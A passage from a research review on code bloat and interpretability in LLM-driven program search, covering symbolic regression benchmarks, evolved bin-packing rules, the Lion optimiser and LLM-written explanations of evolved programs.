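Without the control, the programs were 1.9 to 5.9 times as long and scored no better, which fits the definition of bloat. The ratios are uncertain because lengths varied widely between runs. Removing the control also changed how the loop chose survivors, which may have had its own effects.

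The advice also shortened the code. With GPT-5 Mini and no length control, it reduced the median from 211 lines to 124. The advice included no instruction to write short operators, although it did include a recommendation to use operations on whole arrays, which often take fewer lines than loops.

A single round of rewriting does not seem to have the same effect. Chacón Sartori and Blum measured cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. The original algorithms averaged 6.95, and the five LLMs' versions averaged between 5.60 and 7.51, even though the prompt asked for state-of-the-art techniques. This measure can miss added length, since a long program may have few branches. Still, the result suggests that complexity builds up over repeated rounds.

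### Which causes carry over from genetic programming

The size equation leaves out any growth that comes from the changes themselves. In the travelling salesman results, the code grew more complex even though simpler programs tended to score better, which suggests growth of this kind. A more direct test would be to have an LLM change a program many times and keep every valid change, so that selection plays no part.

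In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) ran this kind of experiment to see whether LLMs keep producing new programs. They used a small language for steering an agent around a grid. They tried 50 wordings of the prompt and three starting programs, and each chain had 300 changes. They recorded both the exact programs and their structures, which leave out details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

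The median LLM chain visited about 10 structures, while subtree mutation visited about 143 from the same starting programs. Some chains eventually alternated between two programs. The number of structures depended heavily on the prompt's wording, averaging 140 when the prompt requested "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 when it requested "a small mutation".

The choice of LLM also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one structure in a chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced as many as 225. Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each combination of model and prompt in that comparison, so the ranking of models is uncertain.

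They did not report program length, but their results limit it. A structure fixes the size of the tree, so a chain that keeps returning to the same 10 structures can't keep growing. This is evidence against a general habit of adding code. LLMs may add code mainly when the prompt asks for an improvement, as prompts in search loops do, but the experiment didn't compare the two kinds of request. The language was also very small, and LLMs may behave differently in Python.

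Crossover bias, one of the five classical explanations for growth, doesn't apply without subtree crossover, but hitchhiking can still occur. If an agent adds a useful step and a useless one in the same edit, a loop that accepts the edit keeps both. Later diffs leave the useless step in place unless they change those lines.

A modified form of removal bias can also apply. An edit can add any amount of inert code without changing the score, but it can safely delete only inert code.

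The replication accuracy theory fits less well. Introns protect a tree because crossover cuts it at random, but an LLM's edits are not placed at random. Protection would also help little in autoresearch, since the loop restores the old version whenever a change makes the program worse.

Langdon and Poli's argument depends on a search that drifts among equally good programs, most of which are long. The chains in Gurkan and colleagues' experiment were free to drift but mostly returned to a few structures, so LLMs evidently don't sample programs in proportion to how many there are of each length.

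LLM-driven search also has its own causes of growth, one of which is patching. In Pelleriti and colleagues' data, a contest program did not check whether a helper function had failed, and a later version added those checks. The repair raised the score, but merging several such checks into a simpler design usually would not, so selecting by score does little to favor the simpler version.

Winning programs show signs of accumulating parts in this way. Edits that add a component while keeping the existing ones were 1.21 times as common in the winners' ancestry as among all edits. Pelleriti and colleagues do not list removals among the kinds of edit that were more common in that ancestry.

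Combining two programs can produce code that only looks useful. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which both parent operators penalise large formulas by an amount that changes over the run. Let t be the fraction of the run completed. The two parents and the child that the LLM wrote multiply a formula's size by these factors:

$$\text{parent 1: }\frac{0.3+0.7t}{100},\qquad \text{parent 2: }\frac{1}{30+70t},\qquad \text{child: }\frac{0.4+0.6t}{40+60t}.$$

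The child's penalty factor is always 1/100, because 40 + 60t is 100 times 0.4 + 0.6t. Zhang and colleagues describe the child's penalty as interpolating between those of its parents, but the first parent's factor rises from 0.003 to 0.01 during the run and the second's falls from 0.033 to 0.01. A reader would probably mistake the child's expression for a schedule, although a single number could replace it.

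Tuned constants are another source of growth. Adjusting them was the most common kind of edit in Pelleriti and colleagues' data, but other kinds were more likely to help. The odds of a higher score were about 1.6 times as high for edits that made the code more efficient or replaced a core part of the algorithm. The odds were 3.6 times as high for edits that added or removed an external library, but that figure comes from 104 edits, and this was the one label on which the LLM that classified the edits did poorly in a human check.

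The amount of tuning depends partly on the edit format. On one contest problem, lines that restored deleted code with different numbers made up 20% of code changes when DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote diffs, and 2% when it rewrote the whole program.

Much of the progress late in a run may come from this tuning. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs, kept their structure and used a standard optimisation method to adjust a few constants, usually about six, in 24 trials. This improved 22 of them. The study compares 15 of these with the best program of the whole run, and 13 matched or beat it. In one case, tuning raised the score to 0.886, while the full search had reached 0.521.

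A person may be able to explain a program's structure but find no reason for its constants except that they scored well. This was long true of the constant that Lomont found by trial.

### Keeping the code short, and what it costs

Zhang and colleagues used two controls on program length. The prompt asked for at most 30 lines, but the LLMs did not reliably keep to this limit, and the median best programs had between 36 and 55 lines. The loop therefore also treated length as a second objective when choosing which programs to keep. An operator lost points for every other operator that was at least as good and at least as short, and it lost more if their code was similar. This tends to remove a long program when a similar, shorter one does the same job.

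In the table above, the controls did not visibly lower the score, but with only three runs per setting, a small drop could have gone unnoticed. The experiment also doesn't show how much each control contributed, because Zhang and colleagues removed them together.

They limited lines instead of tokens so that longer variable names would not count against a program. This is sensible because descriptive names help readers, but an LLM can also meet a line limit by putting more code on each line.

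FunSearch's preference for shorter programs works like lexicographic parsimony pressure, so how much it shortens the code depends on how often scores tie.

Autoresearch needs an explicit rule for changes that leave the score the same. The prompt in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* has the agent keep changes that improve the score and undo changes that worsen it, but it doesn't cover a change that deletes code without affecting the score. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which describes coding agents that build medical AI models, includes a rule to keep the simpler code when performance is equal.

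The agent thus applies the same kind of tie-break, but results of training runs vary by chance, so someone has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie. Comparing runs with and without the rule would show whether it keeps the code shorter and what drawbacks it has.

AlphaEvolve can also have a separate LLM grade each program for simplicity and use the grade as one of its metrics. This could penalise confusing code that a line count misses. However, the students in Hase and Bansal's experiment could not tell which explanations helped them, so the LLM's grades would need testing against how well people predict what the programs do.

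A user could also ask for another version. Pelleriti and colleagues reran the prompts behind 36 improvements ten times each. The new programs usually worked and were almost never identical to the originals, so one of them may be more readable. But the median new program reached only 76% of the original's score.

Researchers could also stop the search early and tune the constants of an intermediate program. The tuning experiment suggests that this would often lower the score on mathematical tasks only slightly or not at all, but it doesn't show how much shorter the intermediate programs were. Tuning would also leave the reader with constants that have no explanation beyond their score. Limits on length don't solve that problem either, and they can miss inert code such as the child's penalty formula, which fits on a single line and always equals 1/100.

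## Short formulas and human understanding: symbolic regression

Limiting a program's length helps readers only if shorter programs are easier to understand. The most direct evidence on this comes from mathematical formulas. Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as a straight line, and adjusts the numbers in it to fit the data. Symbolic regression also searches for the form. People often choose it over a neural network because they hope they can read the result.

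### Fit, size and the Pareto front

The user supplies the data and a list of permitted parts, usually the input variables, constants, arithmetic operations and functions such as sine and logarithm. Every tree built from these parts is a candidate formula. The number of candidates grows so fast with formula size that trying them all soon becomes impossible. Genetic programming has been the main way to search them for decades. Some newer methods train a neural network on millions of artificial datasets so that it can propose formulas for a new dataset directly. Most of the strongest methods also use a numerical optimiser to fit the constants in each formula.

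The usual measure of fit is R². If the data contain values yᵢ with average ȳ, and the formula predicts ŷᵢ, then

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

A perfect formula scores 1. A formula that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

A longer formula can usually fit the training data more closely, so the search has two goals, a good fit and a small size. Pareto parsimony pressure keeps the formulas that no other formula beats on one goal without being worse on the other. These formulas make up the Pareto front.

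A scientist can pick the formula on the front that makes the most sense, but an automated system needs a rule. In *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment*, Otte, Franke and Hutter (2026) pick the formula with the highest value of R² − γC, where C is the number of nodes and γ is the penalty per node. At γ = 0.01, an extra node has to raise R² by at least 0.01 to be worth including. They choose γ from 0, 0.01 and 0.1 by cross-validation on the training data.

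### Three formulas for the same data

Suppose that y is 0.20, 0.38, 0.54, 0.65 and 0.70 when x is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and that a search returns three formulas:

| Formula | R² | Nodes | R² minus 0.01 per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.308 | 1 | 0.298 |
| sin(sin x) | 0.987 | 3 | 0.957 |
| x − 0.3·x·x·x | 0.9997 | 9 | 0.910 |

Each formula is larger than the one above it and fits better, so all three are on the Pareto front. With a penalty of 0.01 per node, the rule picks sin(sin x). It picks the cubic only if the penalty is below about 0.002.

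The choice also depends on how one counts nodes. If a sine counts as four nodes instead of one, sin(sin x) has a size of 9, the same as the cubic. Since the cubic fits better, sin(sin x) is no longer on the Pareto front, and no penalty on size would select it. The cubic's size also depends on notation, since writing x³ as a power instead of x·x·x reduces the formula from nine nodes to seven.

Node count is the most common measure of a formula's complexity, but it ignores how the nodes fit together. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023), an analysis of a 2022 competition, points out that f(g(h(x))) has four nodes and f(x) + h(x)·g(x) has eight, although the longer formula can be easier to reason about. Other researchers give each kind of operation a hand-chosen weight or measure how nonlinear the formula is.

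Simplifying formulas before counting doesn't fully solve the problem of notation. *Call for Action* (Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) merges constants but otherwise counts the nodes of the unsimplified formula, because the standard algebra software sometimes makes formulas larger.

### A measure of complexity learned from people

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Marco Virgolin and three colleagues used a survey to set the weights. They generated 1,000 random formulas from up to four variables, constants, the arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. For each formula they prepared two multiple-choice questions, each with four options.

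One question tested simulatability by asking for the formula's output at given inputs, or for the graph that matched it. The other asked how the formula behaves as one variable changes. For example, is 5√sin(x − 3.14) bounded, and is it always defined, for x between −1 and 1? (It is bounded, but it is undefined over about half of that range because the sine is negative there.)

The survey went to students and staff at the researchers' institutions, and to users of Reddit and Twitter. The 334 respondents each answered eight questions, four of each kind, for a total of 2,672 answers, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

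Virgolin and colleagues described each formula by four counts: its nodes ℓ, its operations n, its non-arithmetic operations f (such as sine), and the number of times c that one non-arithmetic operation acts directly on the result of another. They pooled the answers for formulas with the same four counts and dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 data points. For each group, they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A linear model fitted to these products, expressed as percentages, gave

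$$\text{score} = 79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n - 3.4\,f - 4.5\,c.$$

Adding "+ x" to a formula adds two nodes and one operation, which lowers its score by 0.9 points. Taking the sine of a variable lowers the score by 4.1 points, and taking the sine of another function's result lowers it by 8.6. In the example above, x scores 78.9, sin(sin x) scores 66.2 and the cubic scores 75.3. The cubic is therefore better than sin(sin x) on both goals by this measure, although it has three times as many nodes.

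The weights are rough. On groups left out of the fitting, the model explained about half of the variation, with an average error of 26%. All the formulas were small, and there were too few respondents to analyse experts separately. Including confidence is also questionable, given what Hase and Bansal found about people's own ratings. The questions tested whether people could work out what a formula does, not whether they could explain why it fits a dataset.

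Virgolin and colleagues then used the score to guide a search. They compared two versions of genetic programming on 13 datasets, with 50 runs each. One version minimised error and node count, while the other minimised error and maximised the score. Near the accurate end of the Pareto front, the version guided by the score had significantly lower test error on nine datasets.

However, this compares formulas at the same position on two different fronts, not formulas of the same complexity. On the airfoil data, the version guided by the score reached a typical error of 0.519 with 13 nodes, while the other reached 0.586 with five. The five-node formulas were also easier to read according to the survey model, losing 2.3 points while the 13-node formulas lost 5.5. The score made more of a difference on two datasets about heating and cooling buildings. A quarter of the way along the front, the formulas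 it favoured were about twice as long as the other version's but lost only about half as many points.

The researchers read some of the formulas themselves and judged those from the guided search at least as easy to interpret as the others. They did not test the evolved formulas with other people, so the experiment shows that a search can optimise the score but not that readers benefit.

### What the benchmarks have found

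The best-known comparison of methods is SRBench, which began in 2021 with 252 problems. According to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025), 130 of them had a known formula. De Franca and colleagues say SRBench's main result was that formulas in many cases predicted about as accurately as the best machine-learning models of other kinds.

Their 2022 competition also tested whether methods could find the formula that had generated the data. Most entrants achieved an R² above 0.9 at every level of difficulty, but exact recovery succeeded only for the two easiest formulas, and only four methods managed it. Even a correct answer could be hard to recognise. A method called Bingo returned

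$$0.4\,(x_1+6.25)(x_2-3.75)+10.37,$$

which expands to the target, 0.4x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 1, apart from rounding.

The competition included an expert rating of formulas, which is rare. Entrants predicted COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York State. An infectious disease specialist rated their models from 1 to 5 on agreement with the statement "I trust this model". The winning program, uDSR, produced a plausible linear model with one interaction between inputs.

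This is weak evidence about readability. The only rater was a co-author of the analysis and could see each formula's accuracy, size score and plotted predictions. The published results combine the trust ratings with accuracy and simplicity, so they don't show how much the formulas themselves affected trust.

For the current edition, SRBench 2.0 (2025), Imai Aldeia and colleagues ran 25 methods on 24 datasets, 12 of them from physics and astronomy. Ten of those 12 have an accepted law. Only one method recovered any of these laws, and it recovered just one, Henrietta Leavitt's relation between the brightness of certain stars and the period over which it varies. On almost all the physics and astronomy problems, no method found a formula that was both more accurate and smaller than the accepted equation.

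The latest results on this edition come from Otte and colleagues, who trained a neural network called RASR to propose formulas. They rewarded it for accuracy on held-out data and penalised it for each node in a formula. Three versions with different penalties returned formulas that averaged 27, 18 and 10 nodes on the 12 datasets without a known law. The 27-node version had the best average accuracy rank of all 28 methods. Two close competitors used about five times and a hundred times as many nodes.

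RASR also solved 99.3% of an older set of problems about dynamical systems. On a set based on Richard Feynman's physics lectures, it solved 78.9%, while another neural method solved 89.5%. But a problem counts as solved if R² exceeds 0.999 on test data, even if the formula is wrong.

These two standards can give very different results. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) compares a new method with PySR, a widely used program based on genetic programming. On 12 standard problems, the two achieved a near-perfect fit equally often, but PySR found the correct formula in 8.3% of cases and the new method in 75.0%. The size of the formula also matters. In *ERBench* (2026), PySR was the only method to recover more than a trivial share of the formulas, and it was nearly perfect on those with one to three operators.

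### How a short formula can mislead

One of the SRBench 2.0 problems is Kepler's third law, which says that a planet's year T grows with its distance a from the sun as T = a¹·⁵, if both are 1 for the Earth. Of the formulas on the Pareto front, the closest to the law in accuracy and size was

$$1.98\tanh(0.66\,a-0.56)+0.78.$$

The formula has ten nodes and an R² of 1.00, but it uses tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off, so its result can never exceed 1.98 + 0.78 = 2.76. The benchmark standardises its data, so both a and the result are in standard deviations from the average. For the six planets Kepler knew, a result of 2.76 corresponds to a year of about 37 Earth years, but Uranus takes 84 to orbit the Sun. The R² did not reveal this limit because holding out a quarter of six planets leaves at most two for testing.

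A search cannot avoid this kind of mistake by fitting the data better, because many formulas agree closely over a limited range. *L2G-SR* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x − x³/6, which is close to sin x near zero. In the three-formula example above, sin(sin x) and the cubic differ by less than 0.05 at every measured point. But at x = 2, sin(sin x) is 0.79 and the cubic is −0.40.

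The competition tested this by training methods on x between −15 and 15 and scoring them on x from 15 to 40. Most scored poorly, often with a negative R². In the more recent *Exhaustive Canonical Skeletons Generation* (2026), PySR's average R² on one of the hard problems fell from 0.889 inside the training range to −0.530 outside it, and GP-GOMEA, another strong method, fell from 0.973 to −0.442.

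Correlated inputs can mislead a reader about which quantities matter. In another competition task, the target was a sum of five terms in x₁ to x₅, and the data also contained a noisy copy of each term as a separate input. The best formula at the hardest level was

$$x_{10}+1.53\,x_2x_3+1.23\,x_4^2+x_6+x_9,$$

in which x₆, x₉ and x₁₀ are noisy copies. The formula is short and almost perfectly accurate, but it would fail if the copies stopped tracking the original terms. A reader who didn't know how the data had been made would have no way to tell from the formula.

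Constants cause smaller problems. At the competition's medium level, a program called Operon found a formula with two square roots, one containing 0.19 and the other 0.21. de Franca and colleagues show that if both constants were 0.2, as in the target, the roots would combine and the formula would simplify to the true one. Because the constants differ slightly, algebra software and most readers miss this. Standardising the data also removes the constants' units. The slope in the formula that recovered Leavitt's relation is −0.94 in standard deviations, and it has to be converted to physical units before it can be used to describe stars.

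Experts in a field may notice when a formula breaks the field's rules. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, collected 118 problems from current research, each with a checklist of scientific requirements taken from the literature. On a nuclear physics problem, one LLM's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. Over 9,279 comparisons between two LLMs' answers to the same problem, the better-fitting answer was also more scientifically valid 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure rose to 66.4% when one answer fitted much better than the other.

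### When the formula is a known law

These objections are weaker when someone recognises the formula. A physicist who sees T = a¹·⁵ can derive it from Newton's law of gravity. The derivation assumes light planets that orbit one heavy body, so the physicist also knows where the formula will fail. The short formula leads to understanding in the sense this reference uses, though most of that understanding comes from the theory behind the formula. A formula that predicts how a neural network behaves may have no such theory.

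Formulas with the right form also tend to work better outside the range of the data they were fitted to. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods, each with several LLMs. The combinations that recovered the correct form more often were also more accurate outside the training range. These results are averages over many problems, and a better method could do well on both measures for other reasons.

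An experiment by Huang, Wang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of form. They trained a network to estimate, from the data and a candidate formula, how many edits separate the candidate from the unknown true formula. Their search chose which formula to revise by this estimate in half of its rounds and by error in the other half. On 44 physics problems, 89% of the final formulas were accurate to within 1%, compared with 74% when the search used only error. The formulas were also closer in form to the true ones, though the measure of form is lenient because it ignores constants and treats x² and x³ as the same.

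### Language models and remembered equations

LLMs have an advantage in finding recognisable laws because they were trained on text about them. In LLM-SR, a system similar to FunSearch, the LLM receives a description of the problem and its variables and writes the form of an equation as a Python function. An optimiser then fits the constants. An LLM can also guide the search of another program, such as PySR. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) reports that, on the Feynman problems, 92% of PySR's predictions were within 10% of the true value when it searched alone, and 96% were when an LLM guided it. The figure was 89% when the LLM wrote the equations itself. The results varied widely between problems, so these differences are uncertain.

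An LLM may solve textbook problems from memory. Shojaee and colleagues found that on the Feynman problems, an LLM's error fell abruptly within the first few attempts, which suggests recitation more than gradual search. A remembered law can still be correct and useful, but recalling it is weak evidence of how the LLM would handle a relationship that nobody has described.

LLM-SRBench is a set of 239 problems meant to prevent language models from succeeding by recalling memorised formulas. Of these, 111 are Feynman equations solved for a different variable. The law of gravity, for instance, could become a formula for the distance between two masses given the force. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones, such as a reaction rate with the extra term kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration.

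As a control, they gave LLMs each problem's description without the data. The best LLM found the correct form for 7.2% of the rearranged equations and almost none of the others. The 7.2% figure is low partly because they had removed rearranged equations that an LLM could solve without data.

With the data, the best system found the correct form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. GPT-4o judged whether the forms matched, and it agreed with human judges on 94.6% of a sample. Another system, LaSR, predicted to within 10% on half of these problems but found the correct form for only 6.3%. So a person who reads a formula that predicts well may often be reading the wrong equation.

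Those tests used older LLMs such as GPT-4o-mini. Numerical accuracy has since improved a great deal. Using a small open model, Huang, Wang and colleagues fitted 89% of the physics problems and all of the materials science problems to within 1%, after discarding the worst 5% of predictions for each. Methods seem to have improved less at recovering the correct form of the equation. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports that the methods it tested did so less than 10% of the time, as judged by GPT-5.

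Huang, Liu and colleagues tested memory and discovery separately in 14 LLMs, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. To test memory, they asked each LLM to write the published formula for a problem given only the names of its variables. All 14 succeeded on 11 of the 118 problems, and none succeeded on 46. To test discovery, they altered each published law, usually by adding a term, and let the LLMs run simulated experiments to find the new version.

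Remembering the published formula helped the LLMs recover the published part of the law but not the new part. On average, they recovered the published part in 92% of the problems whose formula all of them had remembered and in 61% of those whose formula none had. They recovered the complete law in 12% to 13% of cases, regardless of how familiar the published formula was. GPT-6 did much better than average, recovering the complete law in 42% of all problems and in 39% of those whose published formula no LLM had remembered.

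## Working out why a found program works

Few found programs match a known law, so someone usually has to work out from the program itself why it scores well. Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who created FunSearch, wrote that its programs "tend to be more interpretable than raw solutions". This is plausible when the raw solution is a long list of points, because a short program that generates the list may show its pattern. But FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items into bins, where the program is itself the solution. Herrmann and Pallez tested the claim on those rules.

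### Three evolved packing rules

In online bin packing, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next arrives. All bins have the same capacity, and the aim is to use as few as possible. The standard rule, Best Fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. First Fit uses the earliest-opened bin with room, and Worst Fit uses the emptiest bin already in use. All three open a new bin only when the item fits in none of the bins already in use.

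An evolved rule gives every bin a score, including an unused one, and the item goes to the bin with the highest score. FunSearch's rule c12 is for bins of capacity 150 and items whose sizes are equally likely to be any whole number from 20 to 100. Its score depends only on how much space the item would leave:

| Space left | 0–2 | 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–9 | 10–12 | 13–15 | 16–21 | 22 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
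| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

An unused bin always has at least 50 units left after taking an item, so it scores 0.99. A bin that would have 8 to 21 units left is therefore never chosen, and score differences within that range have no effect. c12 chooses a bin with a very tight fit if there is one, and otherwise the first bin that would have at least 22 units left.

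Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when two open bins have 55 and 80 units free. Best Fit uses the first bin and leaves 15 units, which is too small for any later item because every item is at least 20. c12 uses the second bin and saves the first for an item that fits it better. This strategy helps only if enough items are still to come. In Herrmann and Pallez's tests with 500 items, c12 needed 2.0% fewer bins than Best Fit on average, but it did worse than Best Fit when there were fewer than 90 items.

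FunSearch's c14 is much shorter than c12 and much harder to explain. It is for bins of capacity 100 and items that average about 40. For an item of size s and a bin with r units free, it first computes

$$\frac{(r-100)^2}{s}+\frac{r^2}{s^2}+\frac{r^2}{s^3}.$$

It then makes the score negative unless the item would fill the bin exactly. Up to this point, the rule in practice is to use a perfect fit if there is one and otherwise open a new bin. But the last line subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score.

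As a result, the order of the bins matters. Suppose an item of size 50 arrives when two open bins have 60 and 90 units free. Before the last line runs, these bins score −33.5 and −5.3, and an unused bin scores −4.1. If the bin with 60 units free comes first in the list, the final scores are −33.5, 28.2 and 1.2, so c14 puts the item in the bin with 90 units free. If the two open bins swap places, the final scores are −5.3, −28.2 and 29.4, so c14 opens a new bin.

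Herrmann and Pallez could not work out c14's overall behaviour from its code, so they ran it on 50,000 items and compared each decision with what Worst Fit would have done. When both rules used an open bin, they usually chose the same one. However, c14 often opened a new bin when Worst Fit did not, mostly when Worst Fit's choice would have left less than about 20 units free in the bin.

They summarise c14 as follows: use a perfect fit if there is one, otherwise use the emptiest open bin if that would leave more than 20 units free, and otherwise open a new bin. The threshold of 20 does not appear in the code. The summary is only approximate. In the example above, it predicts that the item goes in the bin with 90 units, whatever order the bins are in.

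The third rule came from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), another LLM-driven system, and is for the same items as c14. Its score is

$$\frac{r}{(e^{r-s}+0.7)\,e^{r-s}}+\frac{s}{r}\sqrt{r-s},$$

plus 0.5 if r is more than 4s. Herrmann and Pallez find it hard to explain, especially the special case, which can only apply to items smaller than 25. Algebra does reveal some of its behaviour. The first term is large only when the fit is nearly perfect, and the second is largest when r = 2s. An item of size 60 therefore goes into a new bin unless some open bin would have at most one unit left. This describes what the rule does, but it doesn't explain why that is a good way to pack.

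### A simpler rule, and what it says about the code

Herrmann and Pallez concluded that all three programs rely on the same principle and turned it into a rule with two thresholds, a and b. Each item goes into the bin it fits most tightly if that would leave at most a units free. Otherwise, it goes into a bin that would have at least b units left, chosen by First Fit, Best Fit or Worst Fit. If there is no such bin, it goes into a new one. The table shows the best versions of this rule for the two kinds of items that the evolved rules were designed for.

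| Items | Simple rule | Average advantage over evolved rules | Average advantage over Best Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes 20–100, equally likely | First Fit, a = 5, b = 24 | 0.71% over c12 | 2.71% |
| Sizes averaging about 40 | Worst Fit, a = 1, b = 21 | 0.12% over c14, 0.15% over EoH | 3.39% |

The simple rule beats c14 and EoH only by tiny margins, and Herrmann and Pallez chose the best thresholds for each kind of item. This evidence shows that the rule packs at least about as well as the other two, but not that it packs better.

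The explanation also has practical uses. c12 and c14 often did badly on items with other size distributions, but a person who understands the simple rule knows which two numbers to change. Finding good values took a few minutes on a laptop. The explanation also shows that the rule will fail if few items arrive, when it can use up to 100/(100 − b) times as many bins as necessary, or about 27% more when b is 21.

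Herrmann and Pallez asked whether someone could have predicted from a program's code that it would beat Best Fit. They found c12 relatively easy to interpret, but concluded that a reader could not have predicted this for c14 or EoH. Understanding c14 took scheduling expertise and several rounds of experiments, and they report only the experiments that worked. They compare the process to studying a black box, a program whose code nobody can see.

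They ask why the program works, while the definition they adopt from Kim and colleagues covers only what it will do. But their answer is based on the experience of two experts, who did not test other readers. They also acknowledge that knowing a better rule than Best Fit existed may have helped them find theirs.

Reading the code had already helped Romera-Paredes and colleagues notice that several of their programs use the fullest bins only when the fit is very tight, which is half of the two-threshold rule. Herrmann and Pallez also criticize the programs because they found no later work that builds on the programs' ideas. This is weak evidence, because they argue elsewhere that researchers had never considered these particular packing problems important.

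### Reducing a program step by step: the Lion optimiser

c14 has almost nothing to delete, so shortening it would not have helped. Longer programs often yield to a more routine procedure. A person or a tool deletes the code that has no effect, then removes other parts one at a time to see which ones matter (ablation). The next steps are to replace awkward constants and restate what is left in familiar terms. The result then needs testing again, because some of these steps can change what the program does.

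In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) went through all of these steps with an optimiser, the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. An optimiser receives the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Many optimisers also store the momentum, a running average of past gradients. The search began with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and inserted, deleted or altered one statement at a time. It scored each candidate by training a small network for up to 20 minutes.

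Chen and colleagues deliberately allowed statements with no effect, because a large change may need several small ones that do nothing by themselves. Towards the end of the search, about 70% of statements were redundant. The program that became the optimiser Lion had 21 statements. Here it is with rounded constants and some variables renamed, where interp(x, y, a) means (1 − a)x + ay:

```
g = clip(g, lr)
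m = clip(m, lr)            # no effect
p = sqrt(0.627)            # no effect
q = sign(v)                # no effect
q = v - v                  # no effect
g = arcsin(g)
m = interp(g, v, 0.900)
c = m * m
v = interp(g, m, 1.109)
p = tanh(p)                # no effect
lr = lr * 0.000217
update = m * lr
c = sqrt(c)
update = update / c
wd = lr * 0.460
c = square(c)              # no effect
wd = wd * w
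m = cosh(update)
lr = tan(1.457)            # no effect
update = update + wd
lr = cos(p)                # no effect
return update, m, v
```

The inputs are the weights w, the gradient g, two stored quantities m and v, and the learning rate lr, which sets the size of each step. A program found the eight redundant statements by tracing which statements the outputs depend on. The version Chen and colleagues print after this step has 12 statements instead of 13 because it also multiplies by the learning rate once instead of twice.

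They then removed clip and arcsin after seeing no loss of quality without them. The arcsine of a small number is almost the number itself, which may be why removing it made no difference. They also removed cosh because the next training step overwrites its result, m, before using it. Automatic tracing had not identified cosh as redundant because it covered only a single step and m is one of that step's outputs.

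The remaining statements became simpler when restated. Dividing m by the square root of m² leaves only its sign, +1 or −1, so one function replaces three statements. The two running averages also combine into one:

$$m=0.1g+0.9v,\qquad v_{\text{new}}=-0.109g+1.109m\approx 0.002g+0.998v.$$

Chen and colleagues treat the constants as about 0.9 and 1.1 and give the combined value as about 0.99. This looks like harmless rounding, but it shortens the average's memory from roughly 560 training steps to 100. The published optimiser is therefore not quite the program that the search scored. The other two constants became settings for the user to choose: the learning rate η, and the weight decay λ, which pulls weights towards zero. If m now stands for the single stored average, Lion's rule is

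$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,[\operatorname{sign}(0.9m+0.1g)+\lambda w],\qquad m\leftarrow 0.99m+0.01g.$$

This takes six statements. Software deleted the dead code, but people did the final rearranging, naming and algebra. Chen and colleagues note that evolution can also do some of the ablation if the search stops inserting new statements.

The retesting mattered because the search could overfit. In half of 50 runs, performance on larger tasks began to fall early in the search while the score on the small tasks kept rising. Chen and colleagues therefore filtered candidates on increasingly large tasks before choosing one. They then compared Lion with AdamW on full-sized networks. On one image classifier trained from scratch, Lion reached 77.4% accuracy and AdamW 75.5%. With stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), the gap shrank to 0.65 points. On some large language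 and image-text datasets, the difference was not statistically significant.

*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, says that Lion's compact rule makes it easier to analyse and to compare with hand-designed optimisers. The survey also says that optimisers found on small tasks need especially careful testing at full scale.

A reader can predict some of Lion's behaviour from its final rule. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves by the same amount, however small its gradient. Lion's steps are therefore usually larger overall than AdamW's, so it needs a lower learning rate. Lion also stores one number per weight, while AdamW stores two.

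It is less clear why Lion sometimes produces more accurate networks. Chen and colleagues suggest that taking the sign adds noise, which discourages the network from fitting its training data too closely. The image classifier they trained with Lion had a higher training error than the one trained with AdamW (0.75 against 0.61) but did better on new images. Its error also rose less when they randomly disturbed its weights. These results fit the explanation, but a direct test would be to add similar noise to AdamW and check whether the networks it trains become more accurate.

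### Can language models write the explanation?

In *EvoSpeak*, Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) used ChatGPT to explain rules that genetic programming had evolved for scheduling factory jobs. Each rule computes a priority from quantities such as a job's weight, its processing time and the number of operations waiting at a machine. Xu and colleagues say they will assess the explanations for clarity, fidelity and usefulness, but they report no test with people. They print a sample of ChatGPT's output, which readers can check against the rules it describes.

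The sample contains a clear error. Under a heading about slack and due dates, ChatGPT writes that one rule uses slack (the spare time before a job is due) and transport times. The rule uses transport time, but not slack or the due date.

Another rule twice subtracts the number of waiting operations from itself, which always gives zero, and repeatedly divides a quantity by itself, which always gives one. ChatGPT explained this rule only as balancing waiting time, job weight and remaining work. Deleting the dead code first would have made the rule easier to explain, and a simple check of variable names would have caught the error about slack. Newer LLMs may make fewer such mistakes, but readers who rely on the explanation because the rule is too complicated will have trouble noticing them.

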